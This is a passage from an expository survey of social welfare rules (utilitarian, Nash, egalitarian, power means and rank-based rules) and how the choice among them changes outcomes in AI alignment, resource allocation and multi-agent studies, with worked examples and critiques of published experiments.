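One compromise of this kind is the geometric Gini, in which each weight is a fixed fraction of the one before. If the fraction is one half and the worst-off person has weight 1, everybody else's weights add up to less than 1, so giving a million people 0.001 each could never justify taking 900 from the worst-off person. But the twenty-first person from the bottom has a weight below one millionth, so in a large population the rule gives almost everyone negligible weight. Sakamoto makes a similar objection to the wider class of rules that discount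 people by rank.

*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* describes a rule by Hooker and Williams that limits what the better-off must give up. For two parties, the rule follows maximin until the gap between their utilities reaches a threshold Δ, and then maximizes the sum. In the earlier pay-scale example, it selects (20, 13), the option with the smaller gap, if Δ is above 13, and (30, 9) if Δ is below 13. This prevents extreme sacrifices, but the rule stops giving priority to the worse-off when the gap is widest, which is when many people would think they need it most.

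### When welfare itself sets the weight

Hospitals normally give priority to the sickest patients, but emergency guidelines often favour those most likely to survive. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) models this shift with a rule that becomes more egalitarian as overall welfare rises.

Such a rule can contradict itself. Suppose a hospital measures welfare by average survival when welfare is below 0.4, and by minimum survival otherwise. It has one ventilator and two patients, whose chances of survival are 10% and 50%, and the ventilator would double either patient's chance. If the hospital uses the average, it gives the ventilator to the stronger patient and welfare is 0.55, so it should have used the minimum. If it uses the minimum, it gives the ventilator to the weaker patient and welfare is 0.2, so it should have used the average.

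Echenique and colleagues solve this by requiring the level of welfare that sets the weights to equal the level that results from them. In their simplest version, the weight on the minimum is the welfare level v itself:

v = (1 − v) × average + v × minimum, so v = average / (1 + average − minimum)

Suppose 16 of 100 patients have a 10% chance of survival and the other 84 have a 50% chance. As before, a ventilator doubles a patient's chance.

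| Ventilators | Who comes first | Expected survivors | Lowest chance | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | stronger patients | 68.6 | 10% | 0.433 |
| 50 | weaker patients | 62.2 | 20% | **0.437** |
| 20 | stronger patients | 53.6 | 10% | **0.373** |
| 20 | weaker patients | 47.2 | 20% | 0.371 |

With either 20 or 50 ventilators, putting the weaker patients first lowers the expected number of survivors by 6.4 and raises the lowest chance of survival by the same amount in both cases. The rule puts the weaker patients first when there are 50 ventilators, but not when there are 20. Echenique and colleagues prove that there is always such a threshold, and that having fewer ventilators shifts the rule towards treating the stronger patients first.

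Their main axiom is increasing inequality aversion. If an unequal outcome is better than everyone having c, it must remain better when we shrink all the utilities in both outcomes by the same proportion. The other axioms are:

- Monotonicity: raising everyone's utility is an improvement, and raising some people's utility never makes an outcome worse.
- Continuity: small changes in utilities do not cause jumps in the ranking.
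- Convexity: if two outcomes are each better than everyone having c, so is any average of the two.
- Mixing invariance: if an outcome is exactly as good as everyone having c, so is any average of that outcome and everyone having c.

Rankings that satisfy all five use a set of permitted weightings of the parties for each welfare level, and the set grows as welfare rises. The welfare of an outcome is its lowest weighted average under any permitted weighting. The rule is utilitarian if the set contains only equal weights, and maximin if it contains every possible weighting, since one of those puts all the weight on the worst-off party.

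The reverse axiom, decreasing inequality aversion, leads to rules that protect the worst-off more as welfare falls. Echenique and colleagues give examples of this too. During the 1997 financial crisis, Indonesia directed scholarships to its poorest students. We might also prefer two people earning $50,000 each to one earning $95,000 and the other $25,000, but if all these incomes doubled, prefer $190,000 and $50,000 to $100,000 each. The axioms therefore don't settle whether scarcity should make a system more or less egalitarian.

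Doctors with unchanging values could behave differently in a severe emergency, so the change in hospital practice does not establish that aversion to inequality depends on welfare. In the example above, a fixed mix with γ above 0.39 would put the weaker patients first with 50 or 20 ventilators. It would switch to the stronger ones with fewer than 16, because the hospital could not then treat all the weaker patients and putting them first would no longer raise the minimum. The level-dependent rule also needs utilities that mean something in absolute terms, because it gives up independence of a common scale. This rules out rewards learned from pairwise comparisons, though survival probabilities meet the condition.

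### Using only each person's ranking

Mixed rules need at least as much comparison of utilities between people as the rules they combine. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) avoid such comparisons by using only each party's ranking of the possible policies. They do this because a person's behaviour can reveal which policies that person prefers, but not the zero or unit of a utility scale.

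Listing every policy would be impossible, so each policy is described by how often it leads the system to take each action in each situation. The possible policies form a solid shape with flat sides, usually in many dimensions. A policy's rank for a party is the share of the shape's volume made up of policies the party likes less. An algorithm can estimate this share by sampling policies at random. Rescaling a party's utilities does not change the rank.

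Quantile fairness chooses the policy whose lowest rank is highest, and the Borda rule chooses the policy with the largest sum of ranks. In the earlier example, 70 people want answer X and 30 want Y. A policy that gives X a fraction q of the time has rank q for X's supporters and 1 − q for Y's, because the policies form a line from q = 0 to q = 1. Quantile fairness gives each answer half the time, as maximin did, and Borda always gives X, as maximizing the sum of utilities did. Using ranks therefore removes the problem of scale, but utilitarians and egalitarians still choose different policies.

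Quantile fairness comes with a guarantee that some policy always has a rank of at least 1/e, about 37%, for everyone. The proof uses the shape's centre of gravity. Any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side, and the policies a party likes less than the central one lie on one side of such a cut. The central policy ignores what people want, however, so the algorithm looks for something better:

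1. Pick a rank and find the utility each party needs to reach it.
2. Check whether any policy gives every party at least that much.
3. Raise the rank if one does, lower it if none does, and repeat until the highest achievable rank is clear.
4. Among the policies that achieve it, choose the one with the largest total return.

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation of five warehouses, each of which could be normal, risky or having an incident. The system could inspect one warehouse at a time. In one setting, five parties each cared about a different warehouse, and in the other, ten parties each cared about a random set of warehouses. They multiplied each party's penalties for incidents by a random number, so some parties' losses looked much larger than others'. Before scoring the results, they rescaled each party's return so that its worst policy gave 0 and its best gave 1.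 They scored the results by Gini index, where lower means more equal, and by geometric mean, where higher is better.

| Rule | Gini index, 5 parties | Geometric mean, 5 parties | Gini index, 10 parties | Geometric mean, 10 parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Leximin | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

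With five parties, the sum almost ignored one of them. The gaps were much smaller with ten parties, whose interests overlapped.

The experiment is good evidence that mismatched scales can ruin a sum or an egalitarian rule. It is weaker evidence for using ranks, because it did not include a sum of rescaled returns or a Nash rule measured from a reference point. If the Nash rule used each party's worst policy as its reference point, it would have the highest geometric mean by definition.

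Ranks also depend on how a designer describes the available actions. Suppose the system can word answer X in two equally good ways, and the designer counts them as separate actions. The line of policies becomes a triangle, with more of its area near X. Quantile fairness then gives X 71% of the time instead of 50%, although nobody's preferences have changed. This is a serious problem for a language model, which can word any answer in countless ways. The method also needs better algorithms to scale beyond thousands of parties, situations and actions.

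### The best voting rule depends on the goal

Armstrong and Mattei show why choosing a voting rule involves taking a position on welfare. They study rules that give an option a fixed score for each place in a voter's ranking and elect the option with the highest total. When there are many voters, the best score for a place is found by transforming the utilities of the options voters put there, in a way that depends on p, and then averaging them. This gives the average utility for the sum and the average logarithm of utility for the Nash rule.

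Suppose each voter's utilities for three options are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the first place scores 1 and the last scores 0, the second place should score:

- 0.5 under the utilitarian rule, which is the Borda rule
- 0.67 under the Nash rule
- 1 under maximin, which amounts to electing the option with the fewest last places

If 60 people rank the options X, Z, Y and 40 rank them Y, Z, X, then X beats Z by 60 points to 50 under the utilitarian scores. The compromise Z beats X by 67 to 60 under the Nash scores and by 100 to 60 under the maximin scores.

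These results assume that every voter's utilities are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. This puts all voters on a common scale, so it brings back the comparison of utilities that rankings were supposed to avoid. In simulations with 100 voters and 20 options, no standard voting rule was close to the best in every setting.

The lottery from the previous section, which follows one randomly chosen person, is best for every p, but only among rules that choose the winner at random in proportion to the scores. In the simulations, however, random rules achieved much less welfare than the best non-random rules.

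### Giving different groups different answers

If a system knows which 70 people want X and which 30 want Y, it can give everyone their preferred answer and doesn't need to choose between the groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) develops a training method for language models that have access to account settings, custom instructions or stored information about a user.

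Training a separate model for each group works if the groups don't overlap. But a user may be both over 60 and a coffee expert, and with 20 overlapping groups there are more than a million possible combinations of memberships. Groupwise learning from human feedback instead keeps one mix of answers and one weight for each group:

1. For each user in training, combine the mixes of all the groups that the user belongs to.
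2. Ask the user to compare two answers.
3. Use the result to update the mixes and weights of all those groups.
4. After training, serve each new user the average of the combined mixes from every round.

A method's distortion is the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility it delivers. Nash learning from human feedback has the best possible guarantee on distortion, but only for the population as a whole. Brodkey and colleagues prove that their method approaches this guarantee in every group at once as the data grow. Adding groups requires only slightly more data, but a small group still needs enough comparisons from its own members. If a group's members share a favourite answer that the model is free to give, the group's distortion approaches 1, meaning no loss.

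The test used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The six overlapping groups were the whole population and groups defined by age, expertise, gender, having children and working from home. Each person supplied one simulated comparison, and the method was evaluated on ratings held out from training. On average, the worst group's distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning from human feedback. The worst-served group therefore got roughly 93% of what its best single mix could provide, compared with 78% under Nash learning.

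However, an untrained system that served the four coffees equally often scored 1.12, so most of the improvement over Nash learning came from avoiding the harm that population-wide training did to some groups. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played people with different backgrounds and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. The worst group's distortion was 1.07 with the new method, 1.36 with Nash learning and 1.74 when each explanation was given equally often. The last figure was high partly because two of the six explanations were wrong.

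Judging each group against its own best result avoids comparing utilities between groups, much as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does. Within a group, the goal is still to maximize average utility, so a minority inside it can lose out. The choice of groups therefore matters a great deal. Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at a separate sample of the ratings.

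Personalisation cannot help when a single decision applies to everyone. A hospital can give a donated heart to only one patient, and a city can set only one timetable for a road's traffic lights. Personalisation also falls short when one user's answer affects other people. A travel assistant can suggest a different beach to every tourist, but residents still have to put up with the combined crowds.

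### Preparing a small set of policies

A designer can offer decision-makers a few policies instead of fixing p in advance. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) calls such a set a portfolio. For each p from minus infinity to 1, at least one policy in the portfolio must achieve a given share, such as 90%, of the highest possible power mean. In the three-option example, B alone achieves at least 75% for every p, and the better of B and C achieves at least 81%.

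The method starts with the best policy for a p negative enough that the power mean nearly equals the minimum. With 12 parties and a target of 90%, this is about p = −24. The method then finds a higher p up to which that policy still meets the target, adds the best policy for that p, and repeats until it reaches p = 1.

The portfolio stays small because a policy's power mean never falls as p rises. If the target is a share a of the best achievable value, a policy therefore meets it at least until that best value has grown by a factor of 1/a. When the largest possible reward is κ times the smallest, the number of policies is at most on the order of ln κ / ln(1/a), regardless of the number of parties.

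Kim and colleagues tested this on simulated disaster aid for 12 groups of neighbourhoods, health workers' calls to mothers in India, and a simulated taxi serving four routes. The table shows each portfolio's lowest share across all values of p.

| Policies in the portfolio | Disaster aid | Health calls | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 92% | 66% |
| 2 | 90% | 98% | 61% |
| 3 | 94% | 98% | 97% |

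Choosing three values of p at random did worse, with 89%, 93% and 65%. The taxi results were less reliable because the training was partly random, and a portfolio of eight policies covered only 87%.

People can learn from a portfolio without knowing what p means, because they can look at what each policy does for each group. *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location* (2025) applies the idea to areas without a nearby pharmacy. Each plan in its portfolio adds only ten pharmacies and greatly reduces the number of such areas, but the plans help people in different places.

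The designer still has to decide which objectives the portfolio covers. *Balancing Notions of Equity* (2023) proves that a portfolio that works well for one family of objectives can do badly on another, so one built for power means may contain no good option for someone who prefers a generalised Gini function. An error in one party's utility scale can also distort every policy in the portfolio. Finally, someone has to pick a policy from it. *LEMUR* (2026) learns a range of compromises between people who train a system towards conflicting goals, but leaves open the normative question of which compromise is fair.

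## How much the choice of rule changes outcomes

Suppose an irrigation authority has 66 units of water to divide among three farmers with equal rights. Each unit brings the first farmer a benefit of 1, the second 2 and the third 3.

| Rule | Water | Benefits | Total benefit | Lowest benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0, 0, 66 | 0, 0, 198 | **198** | 0 |
| Nash | 22, 22, 22 | 22, 44, 66 | 132 | 22 |
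| Egalitarian | 36, 18, 12 | 36, 36, 36 | 108 | **36** |

The utilitarian rule gives all the water to the farmer who benefits most from each unit. The Nash rule maximizes the product of the benefits, which is six times the product of the three amounts of water, so it divides the water equally. The egalitarian rule gives the most water to the farmer who benefits least from each unit. That farmer gets nothing under the utilitarian rule, a third of the water under the Nash rule and more than half under the egalitarian rule. In many other problems, all three rules choose the same option.

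### Water rights and road space

Shilov and colleagues recommend the Nash rule for irrigation because the value of water varies with crops, seasons and rainfall in ways a regulator can't measure. Farmers usually hold unequal water rights, so the rule raises each farmer's gain to the power of that farmer's rights. If the rights are in the ratio 1:2:3, the farmers get 11, 22 and 33 units, again regardless of how much each benefits per unit. Many places already divide water in proportion to rights, and the Nash rule gives a reason for doing so, though unfair rights would still lead to an unfair division.

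It also depends on leaving out fixed costs, which Shilov and colleagues do because farmers may not disclose them. If the farmers have equal rights and each must spend the equivalent of 12 units of benefit before planting, a Nash rule that measures gains after that cost gives them 26.7, 20.7 and 18.7 units of water. The first farmer gets the most because that farmer needs 12 units of water to break even, while the third needs only 4.

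Their second example has 40 long-distance commuters and 40 short-distance commuters who share the last stretch of road. Suppose the long-distance commuters have already driven for 20 minutes when they reach this stretch, which takes everyone 30 minutes without traffic control. A controller can get 40 drivers through in 16 minutes on a fast road and the other 40 in 28 minutes on a slow one.

- The utilitarian rule doesn't care who takes the fast road, since the total delay is the same.
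- The egalitarian rule gives the fast road to the long-distance commuters every day. Their journey takes 36 minutes, and the short-distance commuters' journey takes 28.
- The Nash rule, with uncontrolled traffic as its reference point, lets each group use the fast road half the time. The journeys then average 42 and 22 minutes, and everyone saves 8 minutes.

The choice between these rules costs no time overall. It only moves six minutes a day from one group to the other.

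### The price of fairness

Economists and computer scientists measure what a fair rule costs in total utility by its price of fairness:

price = (largest possible sum − sum under the fair rule) / largest possible sum

In the water example, the Nash rule lowers total utility by 33% compared with the utilitarian rule, and the egalitarian rule lowers it by 45%. In the traffic example, neither rule lowers it.

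Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis proved in 2011 how high the price can be when every party could gain the same maximum amount and the system can divide resources or randomise. For n parties, the limits are:

- Nash: 1 − (2√n − 1)/n
- egalitarian: 1 − 4n/(n + 1)²

| Parties | Nash, at most | Egalitarian, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 11% |
| 4 | 25% | 36% |
| 10 | 47% | 67% |
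| 100 | 81% | 96% |

In a simple example, four viewers share a television. Two want the same film, and the other two each want a different programme. Each viewer gets a utility of 1 while their choice is on and 0 otherwise. The utilitarian rule always shows the film, for a total of 2. The Nash rule shows it half the time and each of the other programmes a quarter of the time, for a total of 1.5, which is the full 25% loss. The egalitarian rule gives the film and the other two programmes a third of the time each, for a total of 1.33. The losses are large because each hour given to one of the other viewers takes an hour from the two who want the film.

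Actual losses can be far below these limits. In the earlier example where 70 people wanted answer X and 30 wanted Y, total utility was 17% below the utilitarian maximum under the Nash rule and 29% below it under the egalitarian rule. Adding the compromise answer Z, worth 0.6 to everyone, reduced these losses to 11% and 14%.

Losses can also be larger when the parties' maximum gains differ. For three parties with equal maximums, the loss is at most 18% under the Nash rule and 25% under the egalitarian rule. The water example exceeds both limits because the third farmer could gain three times as much as the first. Even when maximums differ, the Nash rule guarantees each of n parties at least 1/n of its own maximum, so the total is at least 1/n of the largest possible sum. Under the egalitarian rule, the loss can approach 100%. If one farmer gains 1 per unit of water and another gains 1,000,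 the Nash rule loses about half the possible total and the egalitarian rule loses 99.8%.

The Nash and egalitarian rules lose less of the possible total benefit when returns diminish. If each farmer's benefit is 1, 2 or 3 times the square root of the water received, the utilitarian rule gives the farmers 4.7, 18.9 and 42.4 units instead of giving everything to the third. The Nash rule still gives each farmer 22 units, but now loses only 7% of the possible total benefit, and the egalitarian rule loses 31%.

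The name "price of fairness" can mislead because it implies that the sum is the natural standard. The utilitarian rule causes a loss too, since it lowers the smallest benefit in the first example from 36 to 0. The measure also assumes that one farmer's unit of benefit equals another's. If we divide each farmer's benefit by the most that farmer could gain, every allocation of the water has the same total, so the price of fairness is zero. An authority that chose the Nash rule because it couldn't compare the farmers' benefits therefore has no basis for saying that the rule reduced the total benefit by a third.

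In lending, an egalitarian rule may leave the lender worse off instead of other applicants. Gupta and colleagues compared the decision-maker's utility with the lowest group utility on five data sets covering loans, hiring and sepsis care, two of them synthetic. Their score is 1 if a single policy achieves the best result on both measures, and falls as the two conflict more. With separate thresholds for each group, the scores on held-out data were between 0.85 and 0.98. When the aim was to close the gaps between groups using one threshold for everyone, the scores were between 0.01 and 0.29. Protecting the worst-off group was therefore fairly compatible with the institution's own interests, but equalising the groups under a shared threshold was not. Because the score adjusts for the range of results in each data set, it doesn't measure how much money or welfare is at stake. The study also didn't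 test whether adding up the groups' utilities would have led to different policies.

### How often the rules disagree

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI models behave in 1,535 high-stakes situations, such as an arms race in autonomous weapons. Each situation has two players with two possible actions each. The utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian rules agree on the best outcomes in 90% of the situations.

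All the disagreements come from the 379 scenarios based on the game of Chicken, in which two players head for a collision and each wants the other to give way. Suppose the players get (3, 3) if both give way, (1, 5) or (5, 1) if only one does, and (0, 0) if neither does. The sum is 6 whenever at least one player gives way, so the utilitarian rule ranks those three outcomes equally. The Nash and egalitarian rules both rank (3, 3) highest. In many of the disagreements, the outcome that the other rules rank highest is likewise tied for first under the utilitarian rule.

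Cobben and colleagues therefore report mainly the utilitarian results, which is reasonable for their benchmark. The 15 models they tested failed to choose the action with the highest total payoff in 39% of cases, so the models' behaviour mattered more than the rule used to judge it. But every game in the benchmark is symmetric, meaning that the players have the same options and possible payoffs. Real parties often differ in how much they can gain, which can make the rules disagree, and the benchmark doesn't test this.

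In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) compared only the sum and the product. They applied both rules to three existing data sets and to two sets of artificial problems, in which three equal-sized groups choose between three proposals.

| Data | Disagreements | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine (dilemmas for self-driving cars) | 89 | 12,600 | 0.7% |
| NLPositionality | 3 | 291 | 1.0% |
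| Value Kaleidoscope (everyday moral dilemmas) | 1,521 | 98,694 | 1.5% |
| Artificial, outcomes of 1, 51 or 101 | 162 | 19,657 | 0.8% |
| Artificial, any outcome from 1 to 101 | 172,144 | 999,901 | 17% |

The paper reports a 15% disagreement rate between the two rules on Value Kaleidoscope, but its counts work out to 1.5%, so one of the figures must be a misprint. If the counts are right, the rules rarely disagree on any of the three existing data sets.

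Moore and colleagues call their rates ballpark figures and note that they depend heavily on the shape of the numbers. The two artificial sets show this. When outcomes are limited to 1, 51 and 101, the sum and the product strictly disagree only if one proposal gives two groups 101 and the third group 1, while the other gives everyone 51. The first proposal has the higher sum (203 against 153), and the second has the higher product (132,651 against 10,201). When outcomes can be any whole number from 1 to 101, many more pairs produce this disagreement.

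A simple test shows when the rules cannot disagree about two options. It sorts each option's utilities from lowest to highest and takes running totals, starting with the lowest utility, then the sum of the lowest two, and so on. If one option's totals are at least as high at every step, every power mean with p at or below 1 ranks it at least as high. This includes all three main rules, provided the Nash rule uses the same zero for everyone. Economists call this condition generalised Lorenz dominance. For example, (7, 5, 4) gives totals of 4, 9 and 16, and (8, 4, 3) gives 3, 7 and 15, so no rule in the family prefers the second. In the three-option example from the first section, A gives 1, 11 and 21, and B gives 3, 8 and 17. Neither is ahead at every step, and the rules disagree about which is better.

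Value Kaleidoscope lists the values relevant to each case and has only two options, supporting an action or opposing it. Suppose three equally relevant values support an action by 80%, 80% and 2%, and oppose it by the remainder. Support has the larger sum, 162 against 138, but opposition has the larger product, because 20 × 20 × 98 is more than 80 × 80 × 2. The sum and the product give different results because one value is almost entirely against the action, while the other two favour it less strongly.

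The choice of rule can matter even when the rules rarely disagree. If a system makes a million decisions and the rules disagree on 0.7% of them, the choice determines the outcome of 7,000 cases, and those are likely to include the ones where somebody stands to lose a lot.

### Consensus statements and health calls

Switching rules made no measurable difference in the first of two experiments with real or partly real data. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a language model with 70 billion parameters to write statements that small groups could agree on. People in the UK were put in groups of four or five, and each wrote their opinions on political questions such as whether to lower speed limits. The model produced 16 candidate statements, and a second model predicted how much each person would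 agree with each one. A welfare function then combined the predictions to select a statement.

To compare the rules, the researchers picked statements using the sum (utilitarian), the product (Nash) and the minimum (egalitarian), and asked the participants to rate them. They expected each rule's statements to do best by that rule's own standard, but none did. The only reliable difference contradicted this expectation, as the utilitarian statements had higher minimum agreement than the egalitarian ones.

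Bakker and colleagues suggest that the utilitarian statements already raised agreement among the most reluctant members, which left little for the other rules to improve. This is plausible, since the model had learned to write compromises and all 16 candidates may have been fairly similar. Errors in the predictions probably contributed too, since they affect a minimum more than an average. The second model learned only from each person's comparisons between statements, so its predictions weren't a reliable guide to who agreed least overall. The null result is therefore weak evidence that the rules are interchangeable, even for consensus statements.

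*Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) found larger differences in a health programme. The Indian non-profit ARMMAN sends mothers weekly voice messages about health, and health workers phone a limited number of them to encourage them to listen. In the simulation, workers could call 210 of 2,100 mothers each week for 12 weeks. Given a request such as prioritising both older and low-income mothers, a language model wrote 20 reward functions, which are formulas for deciding whom to call. A simulator scored how well each function met each part of the request, and a welfare function combined the scores to choose one.

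The researchers tested 12 pairs of requests on 15 versions of the problem, which gave 180 cases for each rule. On average, the utilitarian and egalitarian rules differed considerably in the combined gain of the two prioritised groups, but much less in the gain of the group that benefited less. The differences in individual cases could be large, because the two rules often chose very different reward functions, and the egalitarian choice was more balanced. The Nash rule performed much like the utilitarian rule but slightly worse on every relevant measure.

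On these averages, the egalitarian rule reduced total benefit a lot and raised the minimum only slightly. But all three rules did better on both measures than letting the language model choose the reward function itself, so using an explicit rule mattered more than which rule was used.

Adding objectives also had a large effect. When Verma and colleagues kept the utilitarian rule but added requests not to shift benefits between other groups, such as people with different levels of education, unintended shifts fell by about two-thirds. The prioritised groups gained 15.4% with the extra requests and 13.1% without them. There were too few real telephone calls to show how much a call helps, so the researchers generated those effects artificially.

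### Apples and levers

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained AI agents in simulated games where agents give up some of their own reward to cooperate. In Clean Up, five agents earn a point for each apple they eat. Apples stop growing if waste fills a river, and cleaning the river earns no points. The researchers tried many combinations of training method and settings, chose the one with the highest total harvest and the one with the highest Nash welfare, and retrained each eight times. Nash welfare here is close to the geometric mean of the five agents' average harvests.

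| Selected for | Total apples | Nash welfare | Poorest agent's apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total harvest | 1,405 | 65 | 5 |
| Nash welfare | 1,353 | 270 | 252 |

Selecting for Nash welfare reduced the harvest by about 4% and raised the poorest agent's share from almost nothing to nearly the average. The harvest in the first row has a margin of error of 316 apples, so there may have been no reduction at all. The total harvest also doesn't show how the apples and the work were divided. A third method harvested 1,530 apples, but its poorest agent got nothing in any of the eight runs, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning.

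The two rows differ in training method as well as selection rule. The first method gives agents direct information about each other's rewards, while the second makes them estimate those rewards and penalises inequality. When the training method was held fixed, the two criteria led to the same settings for 16 of 21 methods. The large gain in fairness therefore came mostly from having a wide range of methods to choose from.

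In Commons Harvest, seven agents must leave some apples uneaten so that more can grow. One method harvested 271 apples when selected for total harvest and 209 when selected for Nash welfare. Mohamed and colleagues call this a failure of the Nash measure because it made the agents equal by making them less productive. That seems too harsh for this method, because the poorest agent's harvest rose from 0.3 to 27. The stronger criticism is that a different method harvested 416 apples and had higher Nash welfare than either setting, so a fair rule can still give a poor result if the available methods are poor.

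A third game shows that a large drop in the total under a fairer rule may have little to do with the rule itself. In Escape Room, three of five agents must each lose 1 point to hold a lever so that the other two can leave and earn 10 each, for a total of 17. Normally the same three agents always hold the lever. When the researchers had the agents keep a record of who had done well, the worst-off agent's average rose from −1 to 1.3 points, but the total fell to 13.1. The agents had become willing to share the work but had not agreed on whose turn it was, and exactly three of them pulled the lever on the first step only 18% of the time. With a rota, each agent would average 3.4 points and the total would stay at 17.

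### How many questions to ask

The choice of rule can also change how a system gathers information. Park and colleagues modelled an assistant that asks about users' tastes, and tested the model on data from 5,000 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as favourites. The assistant could ask about some kinds and had to guess the rest. Each user's utility started at 10 and fell by 0.3 for every question and by 1 for every wrong guess.

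The best number of questions was 4 under the utilitarian rule, 9 under a power mean with p = −4, and all 10 with p = −9. Asking all 10 gives every user a utility of exactly 7, while asking only 4 gives a higher average but serves people with common tastes better than others.

This result depends on how the assistant guesses. Since everyone has exactly two favourites, an assistant that asked nothing and guessed "not a favourite" ten times would be wrong twice for every user. Everybody would have a utility of 8, which under every rule is better than asking all ten questions. The experiment varied the number of questions but had the assistant always guess the most likely answers, even when the welfare function gave priority to the worst-off.

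In the theoretical part of the paper, the assistant can change its guesses as well as its questions. As the rule gives more weight to low utilities, the best number of questions can rise at first and then fall back to zero, so a more egalitarian rule doesn't always require more questions. Every combination of tastes is possible, so there is always somebody for whom every guess is wrong and whose utility is 0, however many questions the assistant asks.

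### When the choice matters

The choice of rule can only affect a trade-off if the parties' interests conflict. In the warehouse simulation described earlier, for example, the rules produced much more similar results when the parties' interests overlapped.

The three rules lead to different divisions of the water when some farmers gain more per unit than others. If each farmer gained 2 per unit, they would still compete for the water, but any division would have the same total benefit. All three rules would then allow 22 units each, although the utilitarian rule would also allow other divisions. The rules also lead to different choices when one student learns faster than another, or one patient is more likely to survive treatment.

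When there are only a few options, the rules disagree less often, but their disagreements are larger. When a resource is divisible, a small change in p usually changes the outcome slightly. In the water example, a power mean divides the water in proportion to each farmer's benefit per unit raised to the power p/(1 − p). Lowering p from 0.23 to 0.21 gives the first farmer 18.6 units instead of 18.2. In the earlier example with options A, B and C, the same change switches the choice from A to B and triples the third party's utility. A designer with only a few options can apply all three rules before debating which is right. If all three give the same result, the designer can postpone the debate, although a new option or a better estimate of someone's utility could make the rules disagree.

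## What people and language models choose

When the rules disagree, one way to choose between them is to ask people which result they prefer. Moore and colleagues did this in their 2024 study, which also counted disagreements in existing data sets. They told participants in the United States that a local health department wanted advice on three proposals. Each would benefit three equal-sized groups by different amounts, for example by cutting the cost of a medical visit or the wait for an appointment. Participants had to pick "the best compromise".

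In one question, the first proposal cut the cost of a visit by $51 for one group and $1 for each of the others. The second cut it by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others. The third cut it by $51 for everyone. The second proposal has the largest sum of savings, and the third has the largest product.

Some participants also saw charts. A bar chart showed each proposal's sum as an area, and a three-dimensional chart showed its product as a volume. Each condition had 102 participants and produced 216 answers to questions where the two rules disagreed.

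| Charts | Chose the product's option | Chose the sum's option | Chose neither | Chose the shared option when the rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) | 63 (29%) | 42% |
| Area | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) | 25 (12%) | 73% |
| Volume | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) | 33 (15%) | 64% |
| Both | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) | 34 (16%) | 76% |

People chose the product's option far more often than the sum's in every condition. The product did best with the area chart, which Moore and colleagues had expected to favour the sum. Many people seem to have struggled with the bare numbers (last column). Without charts, only 42% picked the option that both rules favoured, compared with 33% expected from guessing. The answers given with charts are therefore better evidence, but they come from an unusual group because only 646 of 3,239 applicants passed the survey's chart-reading test.

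Moore and colleagues also compared the product with maximin, and people again preferred the product's choice when the two differed. A third comparison used a sum with a penalty for gaps between groups, scaled by a parameter from 0 to 1. People preferred the product's choice whenever the two differed, but at settings of 0.2 and 0.3 the two never differed, so the survey can't distinguish the product from a sum with a moderate penalty for inequality.

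### What the survey can say about the Nash rule

Most of the questions used only the values 1, 51 and 101, so the sum and the product strictly disagreed only on the choice described earlier, between (101, 101, 1) and (51, 51, 51). The product favours the equal proposal, but so does every power mean with p below about 0.53, and so does maximising the sum subject to a guaranteed minimum anywhere from 2 to 51. Leximin ranks every combination of the three values exactly as the product does, so answers to these questions cannot be evidence for the Nash rule over leximin. Only a second set of questions, with values anywhere from 1 to 101, can distinguish the two.

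The result also depends on where the scale starts. Adding 100 to every value keeps the differences between the proposals the same but changes which one has the highest product.

| Added to every value | Unequal proposal | Its product | Equal proposal | Its product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (101, 101, 1) | 10,201 | (51, 51, 51) | **132,651** |
| 100 | (201, 201, 101) | **4,080,501** | (151, 151, 151) | 3,442,951 |

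Adding 30 to everyone's benefit is already enough to make the Nash rule prefer the unequal proposal. Some of the questions were about extra years of life. If everyone would live to 80 anyway and we count total years lived instead of extra years, the rule also prefers the unequal proposal. The survey therefore supports the Nash rule only when benefits are measured from the status quo. That is a natural way to measure a policy's benefits, but Moore and colleagues did not vary the starting point to test whether people's choices changed as the rule predicts.

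They didn't test scale invariance either. A survey could test it by asking people to choose between two options, then multiplying one group's benefits by ten in both options and asking again. The Nash rule's choice would stay the same, but many people would probably change theirs if the larger numbers stood for real years of life.

The word "compromise" may also have favored the Nash product. It suggests that everybody should get something, and the option with the highest utilitarian sum often left one group with almost nothing.

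### Needs, tastes and floors

In an older experiment, the sum and the Nash rule lead to the same division, and almost everyone rejected it. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, asked respondents to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith, who care only about vitamin F. Jones gets 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and nothing from avocados. Smith gets 50 milligrams from each fruit of either kind.

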